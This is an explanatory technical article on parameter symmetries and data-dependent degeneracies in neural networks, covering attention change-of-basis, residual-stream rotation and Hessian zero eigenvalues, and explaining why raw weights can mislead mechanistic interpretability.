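# Parametrization-invariant representations of neural networks, and why their weights can mislead

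## Weights, functions and what interpretability reads

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its *weights* and *biases*. Training sets these numbers, and researchers study them, along with the values they produce on particular inputs, to work out how the network does what it does. But many different settings of the numbers give exactly the same function, so some of what researchers see in the weights plays no part in the computation. A *parametrization-invariant representation* is a description of a network that is the same for all of those settings. The idea matters most to *mechanistic interpretability*, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, because its practitioners treat weights as evidence about the algorithm the network uses.

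### From weights to a function

Take a network with two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, one hidden layer of two units, and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by its *incoming weights*, adds a bias, and applies the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The output is a sum of the hidden values, each multiplied by an *outgoing weight*:

$$h(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad f(x) = a \cdot h(x).$$

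Let the biases $b$ be zero, let $W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$ and let $a = (2, -1)$. For the input $(2, 1)$, the product $Wx$ is $(3, 1)$. ReLU leaves it unchanged because both entries are positive, so the output is $2\cdot 3 - 1\cdot 1 = 5$. For the input $(1, 2)$, the product is $(3, -1)$, ReLU turns this into $(3, 0)$, and the output is 6. The vector of values that a layer produces on an input, here $(3, 1)$ or $(3, 0)$, is its *activation* on that input. Activations change with the input, while the weights are fixed. Deeper networks stack more layers of the same kind.

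A *loss* measures how badly the network does on its training data, for instance the average squared difference between its outputs and the right answers. Training moves the weights step by step in directions that lower the loss.

A *parametrization* of a function is a complete setting of the weights and biases that computes it. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, call the rule that takes a parametrization to its function the realization map, and the set of all parametrizations of one function its *fiber*. In many architectures, a fiber contains more than one parametrization. Swapping the two hidden units above, along with their weights, changes the matrices $W$ and $a$ but not $f$. A change to the weights that leaves the outputs the same is a *reparametrization*.

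### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one vector per token, called the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how each layer applies a linear map to the stream to get its input, then adds its output back to the stream, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

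The layers come in two kinds. An *MLP layer* is a one-hidden-layer network much like the small one above, which acts on each token separately and typically has four times as many hidden units as the stream has dimensions. An *attention layer* moves information between tokens. It consists of several *heads* that work in parallel, and each head has four weight matrices. The query matrix $W_Q$ and the key matrix $W_K$ settle how much each token $i$ draws on each token $j$, a number $A_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. The value matrix $W_V$ and the output matrix $W_O$ settle what the head carries across:

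$$A = \mathrm{softmax}(x^T W_Q^T W_K x), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j.$$

The softmax turns a row of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The four matrices enter these formulas only through the products $W_Q^T W_K$ and $W_O W_V$. Doubling every entry of $W_V$ and halving every entry of $W_O$ therefore leaves the head's behavior unchanged, so a large entry in $W_V$ can't be interpreted without looking at $W_O$ too. Similarly, Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, along with all the matrices that interact with it, would not change the model's behavior, so the stream's individual coordinates have no special significance.

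### What mechanistic interpretability looks for

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's inner computations to translate them into algorithms that people can understand. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists three working assumptions behind most of this research: activations encode the variables of the computation, which researchers call *features*; successive layers combine features in structured *circuits*; and the circuits together carry out an algorithm that people can describe at some level. A standard example of a feature is a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to cars. That neuron forms a circuit with the wheel and window detectors upstream of it and the weights that connect them.

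*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) explains why researchers look inside a network instead of only testing it. The space of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so researchers can test only a tiny fraction of it. A programmer who reverse-engineers a compiled program has the same problem but can get around it, because the code is a finite description of what the program does on every input. A network's parameters are also a finite description. Olah compares them to the program's binary code, and the activations to its memory. A researcher needs both, since a weight only determines how one activation affects another, which means little until the researcher knows what the two activations represent.

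The analogy also suggests how weights can mislead, because many different binaries implement the same program. A compiler can assign registers differently or leave dead code in place, and a reverse engineer who mistook these details for part of the algorithm would misunderstand the program.

### Two units that do one job

Suppose a network's two hidden units have the same incoming weights, so both compute $u(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$. If their outgoing weights are 1 and 0, the output is $1\cdot u + 0\cdot u = u$. The output is still $u$ on every input if the outgoing weights are changed to 101 and −100, since $101u - 100u = u$.

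The plain network (1 and 0) and the inflated network (101 and −100) compute the same function, as would a network with any two weights that add up to 1. Somebody who studies the plain network's weights will report that one unit drives the output and the other is disconnected. Somebody who studies the inflated network's weights will report a strong excitatory connection offset by a strong inhibitory one, and might try to explain what the inhibition is for, though it has no purpose. The inhibitory connection is *phantom structure*, a pattern in the weights that a reparametrization can create or remove.

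Experiments on the network's internals do not necessarily expose this. Deleting the inhibitory unit from the inflated network makes the output jump to $101u$, which looks like confirmation that the unit was suppressing something, but deleting the corresponding unit from the plain network has no effect.

Missing connections can mislead too. Elhage and colleagues noted in an interpretability article on the Transformer Circuits Thread that an attention head might have a weight of zero only because another head attends to the same token and performs the computation instead. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) consider this kind of freedom in the weights a central problem for current reverse engineering, and call parameters and activations "an obfuscated view" of the features a network computes with.

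There are two fair objections to the example. One is that exact duplicates are rare. In *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, Farrugia-Roberts (2023) grants that networks with redundant units make up a vanishing minority of all parametrizations. He adds that training does not pick parametrizations at random, and that redundant ones are attractive solutions because the function they compute is simple. The other objection is that no sensible training run would end at 101 and −100, since developers often add *weight decay*, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Weight decay does discourage weights that large. With the incoming weights held fixed, the penalty on the outgoing pair is 20,201 for the inflated network and 1 for the plain one. But it is lower still, one half, for the weights ½ and ½, where an observer would report two equally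 important units. Weight decay therefore makes phantom structure smaller, but the weights can still misrepresent the computation.

Activations have the same problem. Adding a hidden unit with outgoing weight zero changes the layer's activations but not the network's outputs. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer and the table of similarities between that layer's activations on different inputs, which neuroscientists and machine learning researchers both use to compare systems. For ReLU networks, they proved that reparametrization alone can bring this table's correlation with any reference table arbitrarily close to 1 or −1, if the test inputs are in general position and number at most one more than the input dimension. With ten test inputs, 44 hidden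 units beyond the minimum are enough. They also found conditions under which the parametrizations with the smallest total squared weight all share one table, so a rule for choosing among equivalent networks can make the table well defined. A given training run may not follow such a rule.

### Jacobian, Gram matrix and Hessian

Three matrices do most of the work of finding this freedom in practice.

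The *Jacobian* holds the derivatives of later values with respect to earlier ones. In the small network from the beginning, the Jacobian of the hidden activations with respect to the inputs is

$$J(2,1) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J(1,2) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which hidden unit $i$ changes as input $j$ increases. The bottom row is zero at $(1,2)$ because that unit's ReLU is inactive there. The Jacobian therefore depends on the input at which it is computed.

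The *Gram matrix* of a layer is the average over the data of the products of its activations: entry $(i,j)$ is the average of $h_i h_j$. Go back to the duplicate units, and let the data consist of two inputs on which $u$ equals 1 and 3. The activations are $(1,1)$ and $(3,3)$, and

$$G = \frac{1}{2}\left[\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 9 \\ 9 & 9 \end{pmatrix}\right] = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 5 \\ 5 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

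An *eigenvector* of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and its *eigenvalue* is the scaling factor. Here $(1,1)$ has eigenvalue 10 and $(1,-1)$ has eigenvalue 0. Because the second eigenvalue is 0, the activations never have any component along $(1,-1)$, so adding a multiple of it to the outgoing weights cannot affect the output. The inflated network's outgoing weights differ from the plain network's by such a multiple, since $(1,0) + 100\cdot(1,-1) = (101,-100)$.

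The *Hessian* holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, and so describes how the loss curves as the weights move. If the right answer in the duplicate example is $u$ itself, the average squared error is $5(a_1 + a_2 - 1)^2$, and every second derivative equals 10:

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 10 \\ 10 & 10 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This is twice the Gram matrix, with the same zero along $(1,-1)$. More generally, Bushnaq and colleagues show that when the loss is the squared difference from the trained network's own outputs, its Hessian at the trained weights is, up to a constant, a Gram matrix of the output's derivatives with respect to the weights. Those derivatives are products of Jacobians and activations. A direction like $(1,-1)$, along which the weights can move without changing the outputs, is a *free direction*. Every free direction gives the Hessian a zero eigenvalue,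 but a zero eigenvalue does not always mean there is a free direction. For example, the loss $w^4$ has zero second derivative at $w=0$ but rises as soon as $w$ moves.

### Invariant under which changes, and on which inputs

A quantity is *invariant* under a set of changes if none of them alters it. In the duplicate example, the single weight $a_1$ is not invariant under shifts along $(1,-1)$, but the sum $a_1 + a_2$ is. Rescaling can still change the sum. If the incoming weights of the plain network's active unit are multiplied by 10 and its outgoing weight is divided by 10, the sum drops from 1 to 0.1. The function stays the same because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor. Theiss and colleagues use a quantity that is also invariant under this rescaling. They multiply each outgoing weight by the length of that unit's incoming weight vector,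 then add the results. This gives $\sqrt{2}$ for the plain, inflated and rescaled networks.

An alternative is to convert every network to one standard representative of the function it computes. Farrugia-Roberts gives an algorithm that does this for one-hidden-layer networks with tanh activation. When two units share their incoming weight and bias, the algorithm adds the outgoing weight of one to the other and sets the leftover unit to zero. The same step works for ReLU, where it reduces two such units with outgoing weights 1 and 0, or 101 and −100, to a single unit with outgoing weight 1.

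A claim of invariance must specify both the changes to the weights and the inputs it covers. Suppose a network's two hidden units compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 2x_2)$, and $x_2$ is zero throughout the training data. On that data the units are duplicates, so outgoing weights of 1 and 0 give the same outputs as 101 and −100. On the new input $(1,1)$, the units produce 2 and 3, and the two networks output 2 and −98. A description that treats the networks as equivalent is right about the training data but badly wrong outside it.

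Zhao and colleagues classify parameter changes by what they preserve. A change may preserve the outputs on all inputs, on a given batch of data, or only on average over a distribution, so that individual outputs can change as long as the differences cancel. It may also preserve only the loss, and two networks with equal loss can make different mistakes. The looser the requirement, the more changes count as reparametrizations, and the more of the network's structure a researcher will call phantom.

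*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) discusses a proposal by Barbiero and colleagues to base the notion of interpretability on invariance. Under this proposal, if two internal descriptions yield the same behaviour and an explanation changes between them, the change comes from the interpreter's choice of representation and tells us nothing about the model. The paper objects that the proposal does not explain how violating this principle makes an existing method fail in a concrete way. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) partly fills that gap for measures that use only the weights. Such measures can vary between models that compute the same function, though not all of them vary under every change to the weights. For example, a measure of how the eigenvalues of $W^T W$ fall off depends only on their ratios, so rescaling the whole matrix does not change it. The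 paper recommends prioritising measures that use data, at least until somebody finds adequate ones that don't need it.

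## Rewritings of the weights that never change the function

A network's reparametrizations determine how badly a weights-only measure can mislead. Some exist only at particular weights. For example, shifting the outgoing weights of two units along $(1,-1)$ preserves the function only because the units share their incoming weights. Others, the network's *symmetries*, exist for any values of the weights because they follow from how the architecture multiplies and adds them. Each symmetry makes a particular way of interpreting the weights unreliable but leaves certain combinations of weights unchanged.

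### Hidden units

Take the network $f(x) = a \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b)$ again, now with $n$ hidden units. A permutation matrix $P$ reorders the units without changing $f$:

$$W \to PW, \qquad b \to Pb, \qquad a \to aP^{-1}.$$

The $n!$ orderings of a layer's $n$ neurons are separate points in weight space, so permutations don't let the weights move continuously without changing the function. But because the order is arbitrary, unit 512 in one network has no particular relation to unit 512 in a copy trained from a different random start, and averaging the two networks entry by entry usually gives a network that performs badly.

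In a deep network, one permutation may have to act on several matrices at once. All the layers of a transformer share one residual stream, for instance, so a reordering of its coordinates must apply to every matrix that reads from or writes to it. In *Interfaces and Modules*, Kozyra and Bronstein (2026) wrote a compiler that identifies these shared permutations from a model's PyTorch code. They count 301 independent permutations in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters: one for the stream, one for each of 12 MLP layers and two for each of 144 attention heads. They prove that all the permutations the compiler finds preserve the function, and they say that there are other function-preserving changes it cannot find.

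The rescaling of a ReLU unit is a symmetry too. For unit $i$ and any positive number $c$, it is

$$w_i \to c\,w_i, \qquad b_i \to c\,b_i, \qquad a_i \to a_i / c.$$

This gives each unit one degree of freedom, so ranking units by the length of their incoming weights can produce any order for the same function. The direction of $w_i$ and the product that Theiss and colleagues use don't change.

The activation function determines whether a unit's incoming weights can be multiplied by $c$ and its outgoing weights divided by $c$ without changing the network's function. A ReLU unit allows any positive $c$. A tanh unit allows only a sign flip, $c = -1$, and a GELU unit, the smooth relative of ReLU that GPT-2 uses, allows neither. With batch normalization, which standardizes a unit's input across a batch of data, the incoming weights can be multiplied by any positive $c$ without changing the outgoing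 weights.

### Attention heads and low-rank updates

Doubling a head's value matrix and halving its output matrix is the simplest case of a much larger freedom. For any invertible matrix $S$ of size $d_{head} \times d_{head}$,

$$W_V \to S W_V, \qquad W_O \to W_O S^{-1}$$

leaves the product $W_O W_V$ unchanged, because $S^{-1}S$ cancels in the middle. All $d_{head}^2$ entries of $S$ can vary independently around the identity, so each head has $d_{head}^2$ free directions (if $W_V$ or $W_O$ has full rank).

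Suppose a head has two internal dimensions, its value matrix is the identity and its output matrix is $\mathrm{diag}(3,1)$. It triples the first input and passes the second one on unchanged. With $S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$ the matrices become

$$W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_O = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -3 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_O W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

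The −3 in the new output matrix looks like strong inhibition, but the first output is still three times the first input, and the second input does not affect it. Choosing $S = \mathrm{diag}(3,1)$ makes the value matrix $\mathrm{diag}(3,1)$ and the output matrix the identity, which moves the tripling from one matrix to the other. The individual entries and the apparent division of labour between the two matrices are therefore artifacts of the choice of $S$. The product of the two matrices stays the same, and so do its stretching factors of 3 and 1. The *interaction basis*, a choice of coordinates for a layer's activations, is designed to describe both versions of the head in the same way.

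Queries and keys have the same freedom. Their scores depend on $W_Q^\top W_K$, so the compensating change is an inverse transpose:

$$W_Q \to S W_Q, \qquad W_K \to S^{-\top} W_K.$$

If the head has query and key biases, they transform in the same way, as *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) explains. The paper also points out that adding a constant to all the scores in a row doesn't change the softmax. A key bias therefore has no effect in a head of this kind, because it adds the same amount to a query's score with every key. If it were replaced with any other vector, the model would still compute the same function.

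Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model by adding the product $BA$ of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix. For an update of rank $r$, replacing $A$ with $SA$ and $B$ with $BS^{-1}$ preserves the product for any invertible $r \times r$ matrix $S$. The factors can therefore vary in $r^2$ directions without changing the model, so neither factor alone shows what the fine-tuning changed.

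| Change | Free directions | Reading it spoils | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering hidden units | none | neuron order | the units as an unordered set |
| Rescaling a ReLU unit | 1 per unit | weight size | incoming length × outgoing weight |
| Query–key change of basis | $d_{head}^2$ per head | entries of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ | $W_Q^\top W_K$ |
| Value–output change of basis | $d_{head}^2$ per head | entries of $W_V$ and $W_O$ | $W_O W_V$ |
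| LoRA change of basis | $r^2$ per adapted matrix | entries of $A$ and $B$ | $BA$ |

GPT-2 Small has 64 dimensions per head, so its 144 heads have about 1.18 million free directions between them. That is just under 1% of its parameter count, but it makes every entry of every attention weight matrix ambiguous.

The starting weights partly determine which of the equivalent factorizations a trained head ends up with. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) studies gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps, where the matrix $W_V W_V^\top - W_O^\top W_O$ keeps its initial value throughout training. This matrix equals $\begin{pmatrix} -8 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$ for the plain version of the example head and $\begin{pmatrix} -7 & 10 \\ 10 & -9 \end{pmatrix}$ for the rewritten one, so no single run in that limit can pass through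 both. (Weight decay shrinks the matrix towards zero, but even at zero the head's internal coordinates can be rotated freely.) When Nguyen and Montúfar trained a language model with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which takes finite steps, such quantities stayed roughly constant while the loss fell, though for some blocks of parameters they drifted during long runs.

### When these are the only rewritings

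Parameters are *identifiable up to symmetry* if any two settings that compute the same function differ only by a symmetry. When this holds, removing the known symmetries removes all the redundancy.

Proofs from the early 1990s show that permutations and sign flips are the only rewritings of a tanh network's weights that preserve its function, under conditions that exclude redundant units, such as duplicates. Zhao and colleagues credit these proofs to Sussmann and to Fefferman and Markel.

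ReLU networks are harder, because they can have further reparametrizations at special weights. For example,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x-1) \;=\; \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) - 2$$

for every $x$, though no reordering or positive rescaling turns the units on the left into those on the right. The identity needs incoming weights that cancel exactly, so it is a degeneracy of these particular weights and not a symmetry. Zhao and colleagues report theorems for two families of deep ReLU networks, those whose layers never get wider and those whose layers are all wider than the input. In both, a set of parameters with positive volume has only the permutation and scaling symmetries. Positive volume doesn't mean most of the space, however. In experiments by Grigsby and colleagues, the chance that a network had no hidden symmetries rose with its width and fell with its depth.

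In *Learning on a Razor's Edge*, Shahverdi, Marchetti and Kohn (2026) proved that for deep networks with a polynomial activation function, almost every function the network can compute comes from finitely many weight settings, so there are no free directions at typical weights. The proof assumes that the polynomial's coefficients are generic (outside a negligible set of exceptions), that its degree is high enough, and that every layer before the output has more than one unit. They motivate the choice of polynomials by noting that polynomials can approximate any continuous function, but the result doesn't carry over to the functions being approximated. For example, polynomials can approximate ReLU arbitrarily well on a bounded range, yet ReLU networks have a free direction for every unit.

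*Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) gives a complete answer for a single attention layer. Suppose two layers give the same outputs on sequences of every length, all their matrices have full rank $d_{head}$, and no two heads within a layer share the same $W_Q^\top W_K$. Then the layers have the same number of heads and differ only by the order of the heads and the invertible changes of basis above. According to *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* (2026), the weights that violate these conditions are solutions of polynomial equations, so weights drawn at random almost never do. Trained weights aren't random draws, and the exceptions include a case that matters for interpretability. Two heads with the same $W_Q^\top W_K$ attend to the same tokens, so they act like the duplicate units in a hidden layer, and only the sum of their $W_O W_V$ products affects the output.

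Many current models use *rotary position encodings*, which rotate pairs of query and key coordinates by angles that depend on the tokens' positions. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) proved in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that this removes most of the query–key freedom. The score becomes $x_m^\top W_Q^\top R_{m-n} W_K x_n$, where $R_{m-n}$ is a rotation, and $S$ cancels only if it commutes with all these rotations. $S$ can then only rotate and rescale each pair of coordinates separately, which reduces the number of free directions from $d_{head}^2$ to $d_{head}$, or from 4,096 to 64 when $d_{head} = 64$. The value–output freedom does not change.

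In *grouped-query attention*, another common design, several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. Nguyen and Montúfar proved that all heads in a group must then share the same query–key change of basis and the same value–output change of basis. Their proof covers the weights near a given setting and needs similar conditions on rank and distinctness.

These theorems concern single attention layers, while interpretability researchers study whole models. Nguyen and Montúfar show that a large network has no symmetries beyond those of its parts if a change to the weights preserves the network's function only when it preserves the function of each part. That condition fails when two matrices are multiplied in sequence, because a change in one can undo a change in the other. Tran and colleagues know of no complete account of the symmetries across the layers of a deep model.

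### Rotating the residual stream

Rotation of the residual stream is a symmetry that does run across layers. *ARO* (2026) describes the exact version. For a rotation $R$, every matrix that reads from the stream changes as $W \to W R^\top$, and every matrix that writes to it changes as $W \to R W$. The same $R$ applies to the embedding, all the layers and the final output matrix. Rotations of a $d$-dimensional stream have $d(d-1)/2$ free directions, or 294,528 for GPT-2 Small, where $d = 768$.

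This rotation also changes the products $W_O W_V$, turning each into $R\,W_O W_V R^\top$. Their singular values (stretching factors) stay the same, but their entries change. The product of the matrices along a path from tokens to tokens, such as the embedding matrix followed by $W_O W_V$ and the output matrix, is invariant under both the rotation and the changes inside the head.

Whether a transformer has this freedom depends on its normalization layers. RMSNorm divides each vector by the root mean square of its entries, which a rotation leaves unchanged, so the symmetry is exact. LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the entries, which removes the component along $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$. In two dimensions, this subtraction turns $(1,1)$ into zero but not $(0, \sqrt{2})$, which is the same vector rotated by 45 degrees. Rotations that keep $(1, \dots, 1)$ in place still work, once the layer's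 learned gains become part of the matrices that follow. In GPT-2 Small, these rotations have 293,761 degrees of freedom, so the basis for the remaining directions is almost as arbitrary as before. Fixed position vectors that a model adds to the stream are a stronger constraint, because they cannot rotate along with the weights.

François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, also list biases and the MLP's activation function among the parts that break the symmetry. These parts would break it if the surrounding weights were held fixed. But a bias that writes to the stream can rotate with the surrounding weights, and the activation function acts on the MLP's hidden units, whose coordinates the rotation does not change.

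Rotating an MLP's hidden units can change the function, because the effect of ReLU depends on the axes. ReLU turns $(1,-1)$ into $(1,0)$, but rotating $(1,-1)$ by 45 degrees to $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$, applying ReLU and rotating back gives $(1,-1)$. The hidden layer therefore has a *privileged basis*, a set of axes that the architecture or the training process singles out. This gives researchers much more reason to study individual MLP neurons than individual coordinates of the residual stream. Rotary encodings similarly privilege pairs of query and key coordinates, because each pair rotates at its own speed.

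Training can privilege a basis even where the architecture does not. Adam, a widely used optimizer, scales each weight's update by that weight's recent gradients, so its steps depend on the choice of axes, unlike those of plain gradient descent. If two networks differ by a rotation of the stream and train on the same data in the same order, gradient descent keeps their outputs identical at every step and Adam does not, as *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) explains.

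*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) reports an experiment on recovering a matrix from two learned factors. Rotating the factors' shared internal basis at the start changed the matrix that Adam arrived at by about a third of its size, while gradient descent's result changed by less than one part in $10^{15}$. Adam's solution therefore depended on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, although neither basis gave clearly better recovery on average over twelve problems.

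Two studies found larger drops in performance from rotating weights in ways that aren't symmetries. In *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024), a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters trained significantly worse with Adam after a random rotation of its whole parameter vector. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports a similar drop for transformers, where value matrices were the most sensitive, but almost none for ResNet-50, an image network. Adam evidently benefits from the standard axes in transformers. The experiments did not examine whether features line up with the stream's axes as a result.

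### Descriptions without the redundancy

Physicists call a change of description that has no physical effect a *gauge symmetry*, and some researchers use the term for these rewritings of the weights. The natural remedy is to treat all the settings that a symmetry connects as one object. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the *quotient space* of the weights as the set of these objects, written as classes $[\theta]$, each containing every setting reachable from $\theta$ by a symmetry.

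François and Ravera propose formulating attention and its training directly on such a space, with $W_Q^\top W_K$ and $W_O W_V$ as the variables. These $d \times d$ matrices have rank at most $d_{head}$, and an optimizer that works on them without enforcing this limit trains a larger class of models. An alternative is to keep the ordinary weights and remove the part of each update that points along a free direction. This requires choosing how to measure angles in weight space, and different choices lead to different training paths.

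François and Ravera's quotient space is also too large. Any invertible change to the queries preserves the attention scores if the keys change by its inverse transpose, as the theorem for plain attention confirms. They allow only a shared rotation of queries and keys, on the grounds that other changes would alter the scores. For a head with 64 dimensions, their version keeps 2,080 directions that don't change the function. The two product matrices avoid this problem because they are invariant under all of these changes. François and Ravera present the framework as mathematics and report no experiments.

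Tran and colleagues tested how much of the difference between trained networks comes from symmetries. They reset one attention layer of a trained model to random weights, retrained only that layer, and compared the results of different runs. Along the straight line between two runs' weights, the loss rises, forming a barrier. If the runs differ mainly by a symmetry, rewriting one to match the other should remove most of this barrier. In six-layer image and text classifiers, matching the order of the heads left roughly 60 to 90% of the barrier. Matching the factors inside each head as well left 7 to 12%. So the retrained layers were largely the same up to symmetry, though their weights looked very different.

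The result did not extend to whole models. When Tran and colleagues retrained every layer, the barrier remained on ImageNet and three large text datasets with every head order and random seed they tried. The networks may have computed in different ways, or the matching procedure may have missed the best alignment. Tran and colleagues know of no general way to rule out a better alignment.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that transformers trained from different random seeds compute the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream. It studies models ranging from a two-layer transformer to the small language model Pythia-70m, and finds that a single batch of activations is enough to learn the rotation. The weights were harder to align, and a search over head orders, rotations within heads, neuron orders and neuron scales could not match the rotated stream and the activations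 at the same time. The paper explains this by proposing that each MLP and attention component has several weight settings with the same input–output behaviour. If that is right, trained weights can differ without changing the function in ways that the search did not cover.

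## Parameters that become free on the training data

The symmetries in the previous section preserve the outputs on every input, whatever the weights are. A trained network usually has further reparametrizations that preserve its outputs on the training data but can change them on other inputs. These depend on the network's particular weights and on the data. Zhao and colleagues describe the extreme case of a single input. If a network has one hidden layer whose activations are never all zero, changing the outgoing weights can compensate for any invertible change to the incoming weights. More inputs allow fewer such changes, but some remain possible even on a large dataset.

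Bushnaq and colleagues trace this freedom to linearly dependent activations, linearly dependent Jacobians, and ReLU units that switch on and off together. They derive these sources for fully connected networks and do not expect the list to be complete.

### Why the Hessian has zero eigenvalues

Let $\theta^*$ be the trained weights and $f_\theta(x)$ the outputs with weights $\theta$. The *behavioural loss* is the average squared difference between the two networks' outputs on the $n$ training inputs:

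$$L_B(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \lVert f_\theta(x) - f_{\theta^*}(x)\rVert^2.$$

It is zero only when the outputs match on every training input.

Differentiating $L_B$ twice gives a term with two first derivatives and a term with the difference $f_\theta - f_{\theta^*}$ times a second derivative. At $\theta^*$ the difference is zero, which leaves

$$\frac{\partial^2 L_B}{\partial\theta_a\,\partial\theta_b} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_x\sum_k \frac{\partial f_k(x)}{\partial\theta_a}\,\frac{\partial f_k(x)}{\partial\theta_b}.$$

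This is a Gram matrix of the outputs' derivatives with respect to the weights, the *weight gradients*. Each weight gradient splits into two factors. Suppose $W_{ij}$ connects unit $j$ of one layer to unit $i$ of the next, whose value before the ReLU (its *preactivation*) is $p_i = \sum_j W_{ij}h_j$. A small increase in $W_{ij}$ raises $p_i$ in proportion to the activation $h_j$, and the output responds to $p_i$ at a rate set by the Jacobian $J_{ki} = \partial f_k/\partial p_i$. So

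$$\frac{\partial f_k(x)}{\partial W_{ij}} = J_{ki}(x)\,h_j(x).$$

Biases fit the same formula as weights from an extra unit whose value is always 1.

If the whole matrix changes from $W$ to $W + D$, the loss has zero curvature in the direction $D$ exactly when $J(x)\,D\,h(x) = 0$ for every training input. This happens if $D\,h(x)$ is always zero, which requires linearly dependent activations, or if $J(x)\,D$ is always zero, which requires linearly dependent Jacobian columns. If the first layer has $d$ units whose activations satisfy $g$ independent linear relations, and the next has $d'$ units whose Jacobian columns satisfy $k$, the two conditions together give $d'g + dk - gk$ zero eigenvalues. With $d=3$, $d'=4$ and one relation of each kind, they account for 6 of the 12 eigenvalues.

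The data also affect the size of the other eigenvalues. *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* (2026) bounds the largest eigenvalue of the weight gradients' Gram matrix when the backward factor is the same for every input. The bound is the squared norm of the input matrix, divided by the number of inputs, times a sum over layers of the squared norms of the backward and forward factors.

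### Activations that leave a direction unused

Suppose a layer has three units, and on every training input the third unit's value is the sum of the other two: $h_3 = h_1 + h_2$. If the training activations are $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$, for example, the Gram matrix is

$$G = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 3/2, 1/2 and 0. The zero belongs to the direction $(1,1,-1)$, which the activations never use.

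Let a unit in the next layer have the weight row $(1,0,0)$, so that it reads only $h_1$. Adding five times $(1,1,-1)$ turns this row into $(6,5,-5)$. On the training data nothing changes, because

$$6h_1 + 5h_2 - 5(h_1 + h_2) = h_1.$$

A researcher looking at the new row will see two strong excitatory connections and a strong inhibitory one, but this apparent structure doesn't reflect what the row computes on the training data. On a new input with activations $(1,0,0)$, however, the old row gives 1 and the new row gives 6.

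Every unit in the next layer has its own row of weights, and a different multiple of $(1,1,-1)$ can be added to each row. Each dependence therefore frees as many weights as the next layer has units. Changes of any size along these directions leave the next layer's preactivations exactly the same.

A unit that is constant on the training data also creates a dependence, because the bias acts as a constant unit. If the unit's value is always 3 and its outgoing weight is $w$, setting that weight to zero and raising the receiving unit's bias by $3w$ leaves the output on those data unchanged. If the unit is always off, its outgoing weights have no effect on the output there.

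### Directions that the output ignores

Linear dependence in the Jacobians also leaves parameters free. If $J(x)v = 0$ on every training input for some direction $v$ among the next layer's preactivations, small movements along $v$ have no first-order effect on the output. The loss has zero curvature along any weight change of the form $vu^\top$, where $u$ has one entry for each of the $d$ units in the earlier layer. Each such dependence therefore gives the Hessian $d$ zero eigenvalues.

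Some of these directions are free on every possible input. *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc, 2024) gives the example of a unit beyond the first hidden layer whose bias and incoming weights are all negative. Its inputs come from ReLU units, so they are never negative, and the unit is always off. Its bias and incoming weights can therefore take any other negative values without changing the function.

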